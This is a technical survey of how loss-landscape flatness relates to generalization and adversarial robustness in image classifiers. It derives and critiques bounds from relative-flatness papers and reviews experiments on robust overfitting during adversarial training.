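
### Feature robustness

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* uses the identity to define feature robustness. Let $\varphi_i = \varphi(x_i)$, let $A$ have operator norm at most 1, and let $\xi$ be the relative size of the change, so that $\xi = 0.1$ moves each feature vector by at most 10% of its length. The average change in loss is

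$$E(\xi A) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\ell\big(g(w(\varphi_i + \xi A\varphi_i)),\, y(\varphi_i + \xi A\varphi_i)\big) - \ell\big(g(w\varphi_i),\, y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $y(\cdot)$ is the true label at the changed features. A network is feature robust for $A$, up to a size $\xi_{\max}$ and with tolerance $\tau$, if $|E(\xi A)| \le \tau$ for every $\xi$ between 0 and $\xi_{\max}$.

If the true labels stay the same, $E(\xi A)$ is just the rise in the average loss when the weights move from $w$ to $w + \xi wA$. At a minimum of that loss the first-order term vanishes. Let $w_a$ be row $a$ of $w$, and let $H_{ab}$ be the block of the Hessian with the second derivatives for rows $a$ and $b$. The second-order term is

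$$\frac{\xi^2}{2}\sum_{a,b} (w_a A)\,H_{ab}\,(w_b A)^{\top}.$$

The paper then averages over all orthogonal matrices $A$, that is, over all rotations and reflections. Since no direction is preferred, the average of $(w_b A)^{\top}(w_a A)$ is the identity matrix times $\langle w_a, w_b\rangle/m$. This gives its Theorem 5:

$$\mathbb{E}_A\,[E(\xi A)] = \frac{\xi^2}{2m}\,\kappa_{\text{full}} + O(\xi^3), \qquad \kappa_{\text{full}} = \sum_{a,b}\langle w_a, w_b\rangle\,\mathrm{Tr}(H_{ab}).$$

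With 512 features and $\kappa_{\text{full}} = 100$, a random change of 10% to every feature vector raises the average loss by about 0.001.

A random rotation sends each feature vector in a random direction, so the theorem concerns average-case changes in feature space, while an attacker looks for the worst direction. The paper's appendix has a version for the worst $A$, which replaces each trace with a largest eigenvalue and the factor $\xi^2/2m$ with $\xi^2k/2$. For 10 classes and 512 features, the new factor is 5,120 times as large. Even this version applies the same $A$ to all examples and averages their losses, but an attacker can choose a different change for each image.

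### Rescaling and the condition on labels

Rescaling whole ReLU layers changes the Hessian by factors of $\alpha^2$, which the inner products in $\kappa_{\text{full}}$ cancel. At a hidden layer, where each row of $w$ feeds a ReLU, each row can even be rescaled by a different factor without changing $\kappa_{\text{full}}$, because $H_{ab}$ is divided by $\alpha_a\alpha_b$ and $\langle w_a, w_b\rangle$ is multiplied by it.

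One rescaling does change $\kappa_{\text{full}}$ even though it leaves the network's outputs the same. It multiplies the weights into a single feature by $\alpha$ and divides the matching column of $w$ by $\alpha$. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* corrects for this by dividing each feature by a measure of its spread over the sample. The theorem uses the variance, but scaling a feature by $\alpha$ scales its variance by $\alpha^2$, so only the standard deviation cancels the factor.

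Theorem 5 also requires locally constant labels, because the loss after a weight perturbation is always computed against the old label $y_i$. For example, in a regression task whose correct answer is $x$ itself, the model $wx$ with $w = 1$ is right everywhere. If $x$ moves from 1 to 1.1, the correct answer moves too and the error stays at zero. The matching weight change, from 1 to 1.1, gives a squared error of 0.01 against the old label. The model would therefore look fragile by the flatness measure because it follows the true function. When the correct output varies smoothly, its slope can add a term proportional to $\xi$, which for small $\xi$ is larger than the flatness term, proportional to $\xi^2$. The theorem still holds if label changes alter the average loss by no more than a constant times $\xi^3$.

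The condition is harder to satisfy in feature space than inside an attacker's ball of images. A random rotation can take the features to a point that no image produces and that has no obvious true label. The paper assumes that a labelling of the whole feature space exists, and lists this as a strong assumption.

### What the measure predicts in practice

The paper developed feature robustness to explain ordinary generalization. It splits the generalization gap into two parts. One is the error made by replacing the true distribution with small clouds of points around the training features, and the other is the rise in loss inside those clouds. Flatness controls the second part. With probability $1-q$ over the choice of training set, the resulting bound on the gap is roughly

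$$n^{-\frac{2}{4+m}}\left(\frac{\kappa_{\text{full}}}{2m} + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt{q}}\right),$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the distribution of the features and the largest possible loss. For 50,000 examples and 512 features the factor in front is 0.96, so more data barely improves the bound. The paper acknowledges this dependence on dimension and expects the first part of the gap to be much smaller for real data than in the worst case.

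A synthetic test supports the condition on labels. The researchers drew points from four Gaussian clusters in feature space, two for each class, and fitted a linear classifier. They then ran the points backwards through a random four-layer network to obtain inputs. Moving the clusters apart made nearby points less likely to have different labels. For each distance, the researchers generated 100 data sets, each with 500 training and 4,500 test points, and computed the correlation between relative flatness and the generalization gap. The correlation rose with the distance and vanished when the clusters were too close together. But moving the clusters apart also makes the task easier, so the test does not isolate the effect of constant labels.

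The second test used 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The researchers varied the learning rate, batch size, initialisation and optimiser, and kept only settings that brought the training loss below 0.1. Relative flatness correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than did the Hessian trace, the Fisher-Rao norm, a measure from PAC-Bayes theory or the norm of the weights. After the researchers rescaled layers by random factors between 5 and 25, the correlation held for relative flatness and the Fisher-Rao norm but fell substantially for the other three measures. Computing relative flatness at a different fully connected layer gave a somewhat weaker correlation. The researchers did not attack these networks, so the result applies to the generalization gap on clean images and does not test the clean-flatness claim.

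### A closed form for cross-entropy

Walter and colleagues apply the approach to adversarial examples. They use relative sharpness, $\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, where $\|w\|$ is the Frobenius norm. This measure is simpler than $\kappa_{\text{full}}$, and they evaluate it at one input at a time.

Let $\hat y$ be the vector of predicted probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is $\hat y - y$, where $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. Differentiating again removes $y$ and leaves $\mathrm{diag}(\hat y) - \hat y\hat y^{\top}$. The scores are linear in $w$, so the Hessian with respect to the last layer's weights is

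$$H = \big(\mathrm{diag}(\hat y) - \hat y\hat y^{\top}\big)\otimes \varphi\varphi^{\top},$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. Taking the trace gives

$$\kappa(x) = \|w\|^2\;\|\varphi(x)\|^2\;\sum_{j=1}^k \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j).$$

The sum measures the network's uncertainty. It is 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely, 0.5 when two classes tie, and about 0.02 when one class has a probability of 99%. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake is just as flat as a confident correct answer with the same features and probabilities. This explains why Walter and colleagues found attacked images in very flat regions.

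The same algebra gives the full measure at one input:

$$\kappa_{\text{full}}(x) = \|\varphi(x)\|^2\sum_{a}\hat y_a\,\|w_a - \bar w\|^2, \qquad \bar w = \sum_b \hat y_b w_b.$$

The full measure, $\kappa_{\text{full}}$, depends on how far the rows of $w$ lie from their probability-weighted mean. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the scores equally, so the probabilities and $\kappa_{\text{full}}$ stay the same. The simplified measure changes, because $\|w\|$ does. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova et al., 2024) points out that the simplified measure is also not invariant to rescaling single neurons. But it is never smaller than the full measure, so a small value implies that the full measure is small too.

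Both measures are also sensitive to a change that matters little for robustness. Suppose a network has two classes, no bias in the last layer, and a gap of 5 between its scores on some image. Doubling $w$ raises the gap to 10 but leaves the decision boundary and every predicted label unchanged. $\|w\|^2$ grows fourfold, while the uncertainty falls from 0.013 to 0.00009, so $\kappa$ drops to about a thirty-seventh of its old value.

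### From an input change to a loss change

Suppose that an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ with Euclidean length at most $s$. To bound the rise in loss, Walter and colleagues first translate the input change into a feature change. They assume that $\varphi$ is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that it moves the features by at most $L$ times the distance moved by the input, and that $\|\varphi(x)\| \ge r$. The features then move by at most $Ls$, which is a fraction $Ls/r$ of $r$. Some orthogonal matrix $A$ turns $\varphi(x)$ into the direction of this movement, so

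$$\varphi(x+\delta) = \varphi(x) + \xi A\varphi(x), \qquad \xi \le \frac{Ls}{r}.$$

This is their Lemma 7. By the identity for the last layer, the attack has the same effect as the weight change $\xi wA$, whose norm is $\xi\|w\|$. A Taylor expansion of the loss around $w$ then gives

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \;\le\; \xi\,\|w\|\,\|\nabla_w \ell\| + \frac{\xi^2}{2}\,\kappa(x) + R(\xi),$$

where $R$ is the third-order remainder. The trace can stand in for the curvature in the attacker's direction because, for a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, no direction has more curvature than the trace. Since each input has its own $A$ and its own $\kappa(x)$, the bound does not require a single weight change to reproduce the attacks on all images.

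Proposition 8 of Walter and colleagues adds two assumptions: the network is at a minimum, which they take to remove the gradient term, and $\|x\| \le 1$. They bound the remainder by $\xi^3kmL^3/24$ and substitute $\xi = Ls/r$:

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \;\le\; \frac{L^2\kappa}{2r^2}\,s^2 + \frac{kmL^6}{24r^3}\,s^3.$$

The cubic term is missing a factor of $\|w\|^3$, because the proof bounds the third derivative for a weight step of length 1, but the actual step has length $\xi\|w\|$. A small example shows the effect. Let the input be a point in the plane, let $\varphi(x) = x$, so that $L = 1$, and let $w$ have the rows $(0, 100)$ and $(0, -100)$. At $x = (\sqrt{0.99},\, 0.1)$, where the first class is correct, the network gives the first class a score of 10 and the second a score of $-10$. The loss is about $2\times10^{-9}$, and both the gradient and $\kappa$ are close to zero. Changing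 the second coordinate to $-0.1$ moves the input by 0.2 and raises the loss to 20, but the printed formula would limit the rise to about 0.0013. With $\|w\|^3$ restored, the limit is about 3,800, which is correct but too loose to be informative.

### How far the guarantee reaches

The bound can also be read in the other direction, by fixing an allowed loss increase $\tau$ and asking how far an input can move before the bound reaches it. Walter and colleagues do this in Proposition 9. Their informal expression for the radius contains a term in $1/\kappa$, which grows without limit as $\kappa$ goes to zero, although they give a finite limit next to it. The longer formula in their appendix has the same fault, because the proof inverts a ratio when it simplifies the cubic equation. It is safer to solve the equation directly. With the missing factor restored, it is

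$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\xi^2 + \frac{kmL^3\|w\|^3}{24}\,\xi^3 = \tau, \qquad s = \frac{r\,\xi}{L}.$$

When the sharpness term dominates, the radius is about $(r/L)\sqrt{2\tau/\kappa}$, and cutting $\kappa$ to a quarter doubles it. As $\kappa$ goes to zero, the radius approaches

$$s_{\lim} = \frac{r}{L^2\,\|w\|}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{km}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $\|w\| = 1$ this is the limit that Walter and colleagues state. For 10 classes, 512 features and an allowed increase of 1, it comes to $0.167r$ at $L = 1$ and $0.00167r$ at $L = 10$. Solving the cubic for other values of $\kappa$, again with $\|w\| = 1$, shows how quickly the gains from flatness run out:

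| Relative sharpness $\kappa$ | Radius at $L=1$ | Radius at $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.014r$ | $0.0012r$ |
| 1,000 | $0.044r$ | $0.0016r$ |
| 100 | $0.116r$ | $0.0017r$ |
| 0 | $0.167r$ | $0.0017r$ |

At $L = 10$, reducing $\kappa$ from 1,000 to zero increases the radius by less than 5%. Walter and colleagues plot sharpness values of up to roughly 300 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 test images. At such values, with $L = 10$, the guarantee depends almost entirely on the Lipschitz constant rather than on flatness.

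Comparing the limit with a standard attack requires inputs with $\|x\| \le 1$. Dividing every image by $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ ensures this for CIFAR-10 images with values between 0 and 1. After this scaling, an attack that changes every original value by $8/255$ has a Euclidean length of $8/255 \approx 0.031$. In a network without biases, $\|\varphi(x)\|$ cannot exceed $L$, so $r \le L$ and the limit is at most $0.167/(L\|w\|)$.

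A network that classifies with confidence cannot have a small $L\|w\|$. To give the correct class out of ten a probability of 99%, the network must score it about 6.8 higher than the other nine on average. That average gap is at most 1.05 times $\|w\|\,\|\varphi(x)\|$, so $L\|w\|$ must be at least 6.4. The limiting radius is then at most 0.026, which is shorter than the $8/255$ attack, so the bound gives such a network no guarantee against that attack, however flat its minimum is.

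An allowed increase of $\tau = 1$ is also too large to guarantee the correct label. The clean loss at 99% confidence is about 0.01, so $\tau$ can be at most about 0.68 if the loss is to stay below the safe level of $\ln 2$. Because the radius scales with the cube root of $\tau$, it shrinks by only about 12%. Walter and colleagues suggest a threshold above $\ln k$, but even a loss below $\ln k$ does not ensure the correct label.

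The bound is weak partly because its proof uses a loose bound on the third derivative, with a factor of $km/4 = 1{,}280$ for 10 classes and 512 features. Along any weight step of length 1, the third derivative equals the third central moment of the score changes under the predicted probabilities, which is at most $0.27\,\|\varphi\|^3$ for any number of classes and features. With this limit, the limiting radius would be about 17 times as long, and the best case for a 99% confident network would be about 0.43. Walter and colleagues state that they did not intend their bound to be a tight practical guarantee.

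The Lipschitz constant $L$ is harder to improve, and Walter and colleagues note that it is large in most realistic networks. The simplest estimate of $L$ is the product of each layer's largest stretching factor. In a plain network with 17 layers before the last, each able to stretch a vector by a factor of up to 1.5, this estimate is about 985. The true constant may be far smaller, since the layers need not stretch the same directions. But Walter and colleagues observed in their 2024 paper that global constants are usually too loose to be useful and local ones are impractical to compute.

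With a Lipschitz constant in hand, one can also guarantee the label without any reference to flatness. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest, and $\|w\|_2$ the spectral norm of $w$. An input change of length $s$ alters the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2Ls$, so the label cannot change while

$$s < \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2\,L}.$$

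In the example in the plane, $\gamma = 20$ and $\|w\|_2 \approx 141$, which gives a radius of 0.1, the exact distance to the decision boundary. Doubling $w$ doubles both $\gamma$ and $\|w\|_2$, so the radius stays the same, but $\kappa$ falls sharply. $\kappa$ therefore partly measures the scale of the scores, which does not affect whether a small input change can alter the label.

Walter and colleagues defend a local version of the claim that flatness on clean inputs implies robustness. Low sharpness slows the rise of the loss, but only near a given input and if the gradient is negligible. In their experiments with rescaled last layers, the loss stays nearly constant for some distance from the input and then climbs abruptly.

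### Is the network at a minimum?

Proposition 8 drops the gradient term because the network is at a minimum. But a minimum of the average loss only makes the average gradient zero. Suppose the training set contains the same image twice, once labelled "cat" and once "dog". The best the network can do is give each label a probability of one half. The two gradients then cancel, but each has norm $0.71\,\|\varphi(x)\|$, so an attacker who targets one of the two examples can raise its loss at first order. The condition doesn't constrain the gradients on test images, since training doesn't set even their average to zero.

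When the network classifies an image confidently, the gradient is small, but the curvature is small in the same proportion. With two classes and a probability $p$ for the correct one, the gradient term is $\sqrt2\,(1-p)\,\xi\|w\|\|\varphi\|$ and the sharpness term is $p(1-p)\,\xi^2\|w\|^2\|\varphi\|^2$, so both contain the factor $1-p$. The gradient term is larger as long as $\xi\|w\|\|\varphi\|$, which limits how far the scores can move, stays below about 1.4. For example, with $p = 0.99$, $\|w\|\|\varphi\| = 10$ and $\xi = 0.05$, the gradient term is 0.0071 and the sharpness term is 0.0025. The bound therefore omits the larger term when perturbations are small. Restoring the gradient term repairs the bound, but the guarantee then no longer depends on flatness alone.

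For many networks the minimum does not exist. If the last layer classifies every training example correctly, multiplying $w$ by any factor above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss, so no finite $w$ minimises it. In a remark on a related lemma, Walter and colleagues acknowledge that full confidence would require an infinite gap between scores. They trained their own networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights and can create a finite minimum. At such a minimum, however, the gradient of the loss is not zero, because it balances the gradient of the penalty.

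Robustness may also depend on how closely training approaches the unreachable minimum. Haldar et al. (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, report that longer training or second-order optimisation substantially improved robustness without adversarial training. They also found that batch normalisation, which standardises activations within a network, suppressed these gains. They explain these results by incomplete convergence, which cannot be represented in a theory that assumes the network is already at a minimum.

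### Does the last layer determine the rest?

Measuring sharpness only at the last layer raises the question of whether the earlier layers could be much sharper. Walter and colleagues argue that they inherit all their curvature from the last one. Let $H^l$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to the values that enter the ReLUs of layer $l$, $W_l$ that layer's weights, and $D_l$ a diagonal matrix with ones for the active ReLUs and zeros for the rest. In a ReLU network the curvature passes backwards as

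$$H^{l-1} = W_l^{\top} D_l H^l D_l W_l,$$

because a ReLU has no second derivative except at its kink. If the Hessian is zero at the last layer, it is therefore zero at every earlier one.

They conclude from this that any sharpness measure based on the Hessian reaches its maximum at the last layer. That does not follow when the last Hessian is merely small. The recurrence multiplies by $W_l$ twice, so if a layer stretches some direction by a factor of 3, the curvature along it can grow by a factor of 9. Several such layers compound the growth.

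Walter and colleagues also estimated relative sharpness in five layers of a WideResNet-28-4, another residual network, while attacking 500 images. Sharpness rises and then falls during the attack in every layer, which they treat as support for their focus on the last layer. This shared pattern suggests that confidence influences curvature throughout the network. However, the plotted scale extends to about 40 for the last layer and to about 1,500 for the layer four places earlier, which contradicts the claim that relative sharpness is greatest in the last layer.

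An exact zero at the last layer would not make the whole Hessian vanish, contrary to the claim in the paper's appendix. The blocks that pair weights from two different layers also contain the gradient of the loss, which is large when the network is confidently wrong. These blocks lie off the diagonal, so the trace does not include them. Walter and colleagues exclude transformers from their argument because attention can add its own curvature.

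## Robust overfitting and the flatness of the adversarial loss

The bounds in the last two sections start from the flatness of the clean loss. The robust-flatness claim is instead about the loss on attacked images. The evidence for it comes mostly from experiments on adversarial training, where a network can become less robust on new images as training continues.

### Robustness lost late in training

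In ordinary training, people usually train a large network for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling even after the network fits all its training examples. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that training this long does serious harm in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, cutting the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Robust test error reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while robust loss on the training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting.

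The final robust error was 6.6 percentage points above its lowest value on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 6.7 points above it on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the rise was 22.8 points, even with a smaller limit of $4/255$ on the change to each pixel. When the limit was on the perturbation's Euclidean length instead, the rise on the three smaller data sets was only 1.2 to 5.7 points.

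The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out images. It accounts for much of what had looked like algorithmic progress. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, but that figure came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the published figure. Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its test error, which makes the early-stopped results look slightly better than they should.

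They also tested some likely causes. Smoother learning rate schedules gave smoother error curves that still turned upwards, and the lowest error was always higher than with sudden cuts to the rate. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Penalties on the weights and two common ways of altering training images helped to varying degrees, but none beat early stopping. Extra unlabelled images were the one partial exception. With them, test error varied wildly between epochs, but at some epochs it was lower than early stopping alone could achieve.

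*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that after 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a PreAct ResNet-18, a common residual network, had a robust accuracy of 84% on training images and 43% on test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test clean accuracy stays below 10 points.

### Why the attack must follow the weights

Prabhu and colleagues found that adversarial training sharpened the weight landscape. They started with a ResNet-32 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, made one adversarial copy of each training image, and fine-tuned the network on the originals and copies for 200 epochs. This was much weaker than min-max training, because the copies never changed as the network learned. The network fine-tuned on PGD copies classified only 51.2% of images correctly under a PGD attack limited to $1/255$. Prabhu and colleagues also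 warned that starting from a trained network might affect the landscape.

Yu and colleagues compared a min-max-trained network with an ordinary network of the same design. Under an attack of size $8/255$, the min-max-trained network had 44.71% accuracy and the ordinary one had 0.0%, yet their loss landscapes in weight space looked equally wide and flat.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* attributes both results to adversarial examples that were made for the original weights and reused after the weights changed, which underestimates the robust loss. Yu and colleagues do not mention attacked inputs in their text about these plots, so their plots may show the clean loss. In either case, the plots would not show the robust loss.

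A linear classifier shows how much a plot can miss when it reuses adversarial examples. Suppose the classifier's score for the correct class is $\sum_j w_j x_j$. The worst perturbation moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$. If the weights change to $w'$, the old perturbation lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_j \mathrm{sign}(w_j)\,w'_j$, but the worst perturbation for $w'$ lowers it by $\varepsilon\sum_j |w'_j|$. If all the original weights have the same magnitude and we add Gaussian noise to them with a standard deviation equal to that magnitude, the old perturbation lowers the score by as much as before on average. The new one lowers it by 17% more, an increase that a plot with reused examples would miss.

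The corrected method draws a random direction $d$ in weight space and scales each filter of $d$ to the norm of the matching filter in the network. It then plots

$$g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f(x_i+\delta;\, w+\alpha d),\, y_i\big),$$

running PGD afresh for every value of $\alpha$. Ten random directions gave curves of similar shape. One such curve took about two hours on a single graphics card and a two-dimensional surface about four days, so most of the published plots follow a single direction.

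Measured by this method, the loss landscape of the PreAct ResNet-18 was flat and the robust generalization gap was small until epoch 103, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, when test robustness peaked. The gap then widened and the landscape sharpened. The same happened with two other architectures, on SVHN and CIFAR-100, and with attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Both changes came after about epoch 120 under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually, and near epoch 175 under a schedule that raises the rate before lowering it.

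A lower learning rate could cause both the sharpening and the overfitting. Ma and Ying argue from stability that it lets training settle at sharper minima, and it may also let the network fit attacked training images more closely. Their theory covers the squared loss, so it only suggests this explanation for cross-entropy. On SVHN, though, the network began to overfit and the loss landscape sharpened around epoch 10, long before the first scheduled cut in the learning rate.

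These plots compare adversarially trained networks with each other, whereas Prabhu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues compared them with ordinarily trained ones. Adversarial training might sharpen the landscape overall even if the flatter of two adversarially trained networks generalizes better. *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) states such a result in its title. Sharpening occurs in that model because the curvature of the loss is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. For a correctly classified example, an attack that lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes this factor about nine times as large.

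### Two measures of robust flatness

Stutz and colleagues found that plots were a poor basis for comparing networks. Training with smaller batches or with the Adam optimiser lowered robust error, but the plotted loss landscapes did not look flatter. They therefore replaced the plots with the average-case and worst-case measures, applied to the robust loss, and limited the change in each layer's weights to a fraction $\xi$ of their norm. Some recent work still omits this limit. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) plots the loss along random directions of length 1, whatever the size of the weights, and takes a flatter plot as a sign of higher robust accuracy.

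For the average case, Stutz and colleagues drew ten random weight perturbations with $\xi=0.5$ for each batch of 128 images and ran 20 steps of PGD on the images at each one. For the worst case, they adjusted the weights and the images together for 20 gradient steps and kept the worst of ten attempts. The allowed weight change in the worst case was $\xi=0.00075$ according to the main text and $0.003$ according to the supplement, which is about 670 or 170 times smaller than in the average case. They chose a new worst-case weight perturbation for each batch, so their worst-case figure should exceed the increase that any single perturbation could cause over all the images.

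They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, with batches of 128 images and seven PGD steps per update at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The learning rate began at 0.05 and fell by a factor of ten after 60, 90 and 120 epochs. They state a weight decay of 0.005 for this baseline, but their detailed results list 0.005 as a separate variant with lower error, so the stated value is probably a mistake. They then varied the training method, without early stopping, and measured robustness and flatness on 1,000 test images.

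| Training method | Robust test error (%) | Robust training error (%) | Robust test loss | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 43.2 | 1.2 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 47.9 | 1.3 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 43.1 | 1.3 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Label noise | 56.2 | 30.0 | 1.6 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| TRADES | 56.7 | 15.8 | 1.7 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
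| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 46.1 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU activation | 60.0 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 8.0 | 2.1 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Baseline | 62.8 | 10.7 | 3.9 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Constant learning rate | 62.9 | 37.8 | 1.9 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

AutoAugment heavily distorts the training images, Entropy-SGD searches for wide minima, and SiLU is a smooth replacement for the ReLU. Label noise assigns random labels to 30% of the images in each batch, while label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability of only 70%.

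Across all their networks, Stutz and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.85 between the average-case flatness of the robust loss and the robust loss itself, so flatter networks tended to have lower robust loss. The correlation was 0.54 for worst-case flatness and 0.27 for average-case flatness of the clean loss. Even among adversarially trained networks, then, the strength of the correlation depends on which loss is used to measure flatness.

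Sharpness and test loss also rose within a single training run once the baseline began to overfit. Both stayed lower for methods that overfit little, such as AutoAugment.

If the test landscape is the training landscape displaced by a vector $u$, the test loss at a training minimum exceeds the training loss by about $\tfrac12 u^\top H u$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the robust loss. Average-case flatness should predict this gap better if $u$ has no preferred direction, and worst-case flatness should predict it better if $u$ lines up with the steepest direction. The higher correlation for the average-case measure fits a $u$ with no preferred direction. But the worst-case measure is also noisier, which could lower its correlation. When Stutz and colleagues retrained the baseline, its worst-case value changed from 6.49 to 5.1.

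They measured flatness mainly on test images, but the claim is that a flat *training* landscape makes robustness carry over to test images. Average-case flatness on training images still predicted test robustness, but less well. The training and test landscapes can differ. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) compares ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-100 with either random weight perturbations or SAM. One network trained with random perturbations had a flatter minimum on the training data than any SAM network, but two SAM networks had flatter minima on the test data.

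### Robust loss is not robust error

The correlation of 0.85 is with robust loss, but most people want to reduce robust error. Stutz and colleagues plotted the two against each other and saw a bend near a loss of 2.3, which is $\ln 10$, the value above which an image is certain to be misclassified. Lower robust loss goes with lower robust error below the bend but makes little difference to the error above it.

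The bend arises because a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average loss. Reducing the loss on a misclassified image from 6 to 4 lowers the network's confidence in the wrong class but doesn't correct the mistake. Overfitted networks are often in the range where the loss can change a lot with little change in error. In a run that started with a learning rate of 0.1, the early-stopped network had a robust loss of 1.39 and a robust error of 54.2%. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled to 3.65, but the error had risen only to 61.9%.

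Based on their tables, across 18 of the 19 methods in their summary, average-case flatness has a correlation of about 0.95 with robust loss but only about 0.64 with robust error. Even the correlation with loss comes largely from the contrast between networks that overfitted badly and those that did not. Among the ten methods with the lowest robust error, the correlation with loss drops to about 0.24. Some drop is normal over a narrower range, but flatness is a poor predictor of robust loss among these ten.

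The constant learning rate is an example of the same problem. It produced a network much flatter than the baseline by both measures, with half the robust loss, but its robust error was 0.1 points higher. Training with batches of eight images produced a network that was sharper than the baseline by both measures, at 1.55 and 12.27, but its robust error was 58.2%, more than four points lower than the baseline's.

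Confidence may explain much of the connection between flatness and robust loss. Suppose a network with two classes classifies one attacked image correctly, with a score gap of 3 in favour of the right class, and another wrongly, with a gap of 3 in favour of the wrong class. A random weight perturbation raises or lowers each gap by 4 with equal probability. The robust loss is 1.55, and the perturbation raises it by 0.61 on average, which is the average-case sharpness. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles the score gaps to 6 and the changes to 8, because the size of the perturbation is relative to the weights. Robust loss rises to 3.00 and average-case sharpness to 1.06, but the robust error is still 50%. The layer-by-layer limit on the perturbation removes the effect of rescalings that leave the network's outputs unchanged, but this rescaling changes the outputs by making the network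 more confident, so its effect remains.

Label smoothing discourages confidence directly, and its results resemble this example in reverse. It almost halved both average-case sharpness and robust loss compared with the baseline, but lowered robust error by only 1.6 points. The standard error of each error rate is about 1.5 points, given 1,000 test images and an error near 60%. Label noise, which on average trains the network towards nearly the same probabilities as label smoothing, lowered robust error by 6.6 points. Stutz and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness might explain the larger reduction.

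They also measured eight networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, whose developers had used early stopping. As a group, these were flatter and more robust than their own networks. Within the group, however, sharper networks tended to have lower robust loss, with a correlation of about $-0.84$ between average-case sharpness and robust loss. Eight networks with different architectures and training data cannot establish a general rule. The flattest of them, by Pang and colleagues, had an average-case value of 0.08. It misclassified only 14.9% of clean images, but its clean loss was 1.84, not far below the 2.3 of a uniform guess, so its confidence was very low. To separate flatness from confidence, one could rescale every network's scores to the same average confidence before measuring flatness.

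### Flatness and fitting less

Many of the flat networks in the table also fit the training images poorly under attack. The baseline has a robust training error of 10.7%, compared with 43% to 48% for AWP, AutoAugment, Entropy-SGD and extra unlabelled images. Stutz and colleagues note that methods which reduce overfitting generally keep the training loss from converging, so the gap between robust training and test error narrows both because training error rises and because test error falls.

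*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* concludes that a flat landscape improves test robustness only if training robustness is also high. Early stopping is the clearest example. In the paper's comparison, the early-stopped network had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robustness, but not the highest test robustness, and its robust accuracy was only about 60% even on the training images. A flatter landscape doesn't require giving up all training robustness, however. TRADES had a robust training error of 15.8%, not far from the baseline's, but less than half the baseline's average-case sharpness.

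The gains from flatter methods also look smaller when compared with early stopping, which lowered the baseline's robust error to 54.6%, from 62.8% at the end of training. Of the 18 alternatives in the summary by Stutz and colleagues, only four ended below 54.6%, and except for extra unlabelled images their advantage was at most one point. Entropy-SGD, which explicitly seeks flat minima, ended at 58.6% and reached only 56.9% with early stopping. Limiting the size of individual weights, which Stutz and colleagues also expected to improve flatness, gave 56.5%. Strengthening that limit improved robustness and worst-case flatness but worsened average-case flatness.

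These comparisons support a connection between sharpening and robust overfitting, but they do not show that sharpening causes the overfitting. Each method also changes other things, including how closely the network fits the training data and how confident it becomes.

### Other explanations of robust overfitting

Researchers have not settled on one cause of robust overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper on training small networks to imitate robust ones, summarises earlier studies and lists sharp loss landscapes and the memorisation of non-robust examples as key factors. According to the same summary, early stopping and weight averaging, which replaces the final weights with their average over training, only partly solve the problem.

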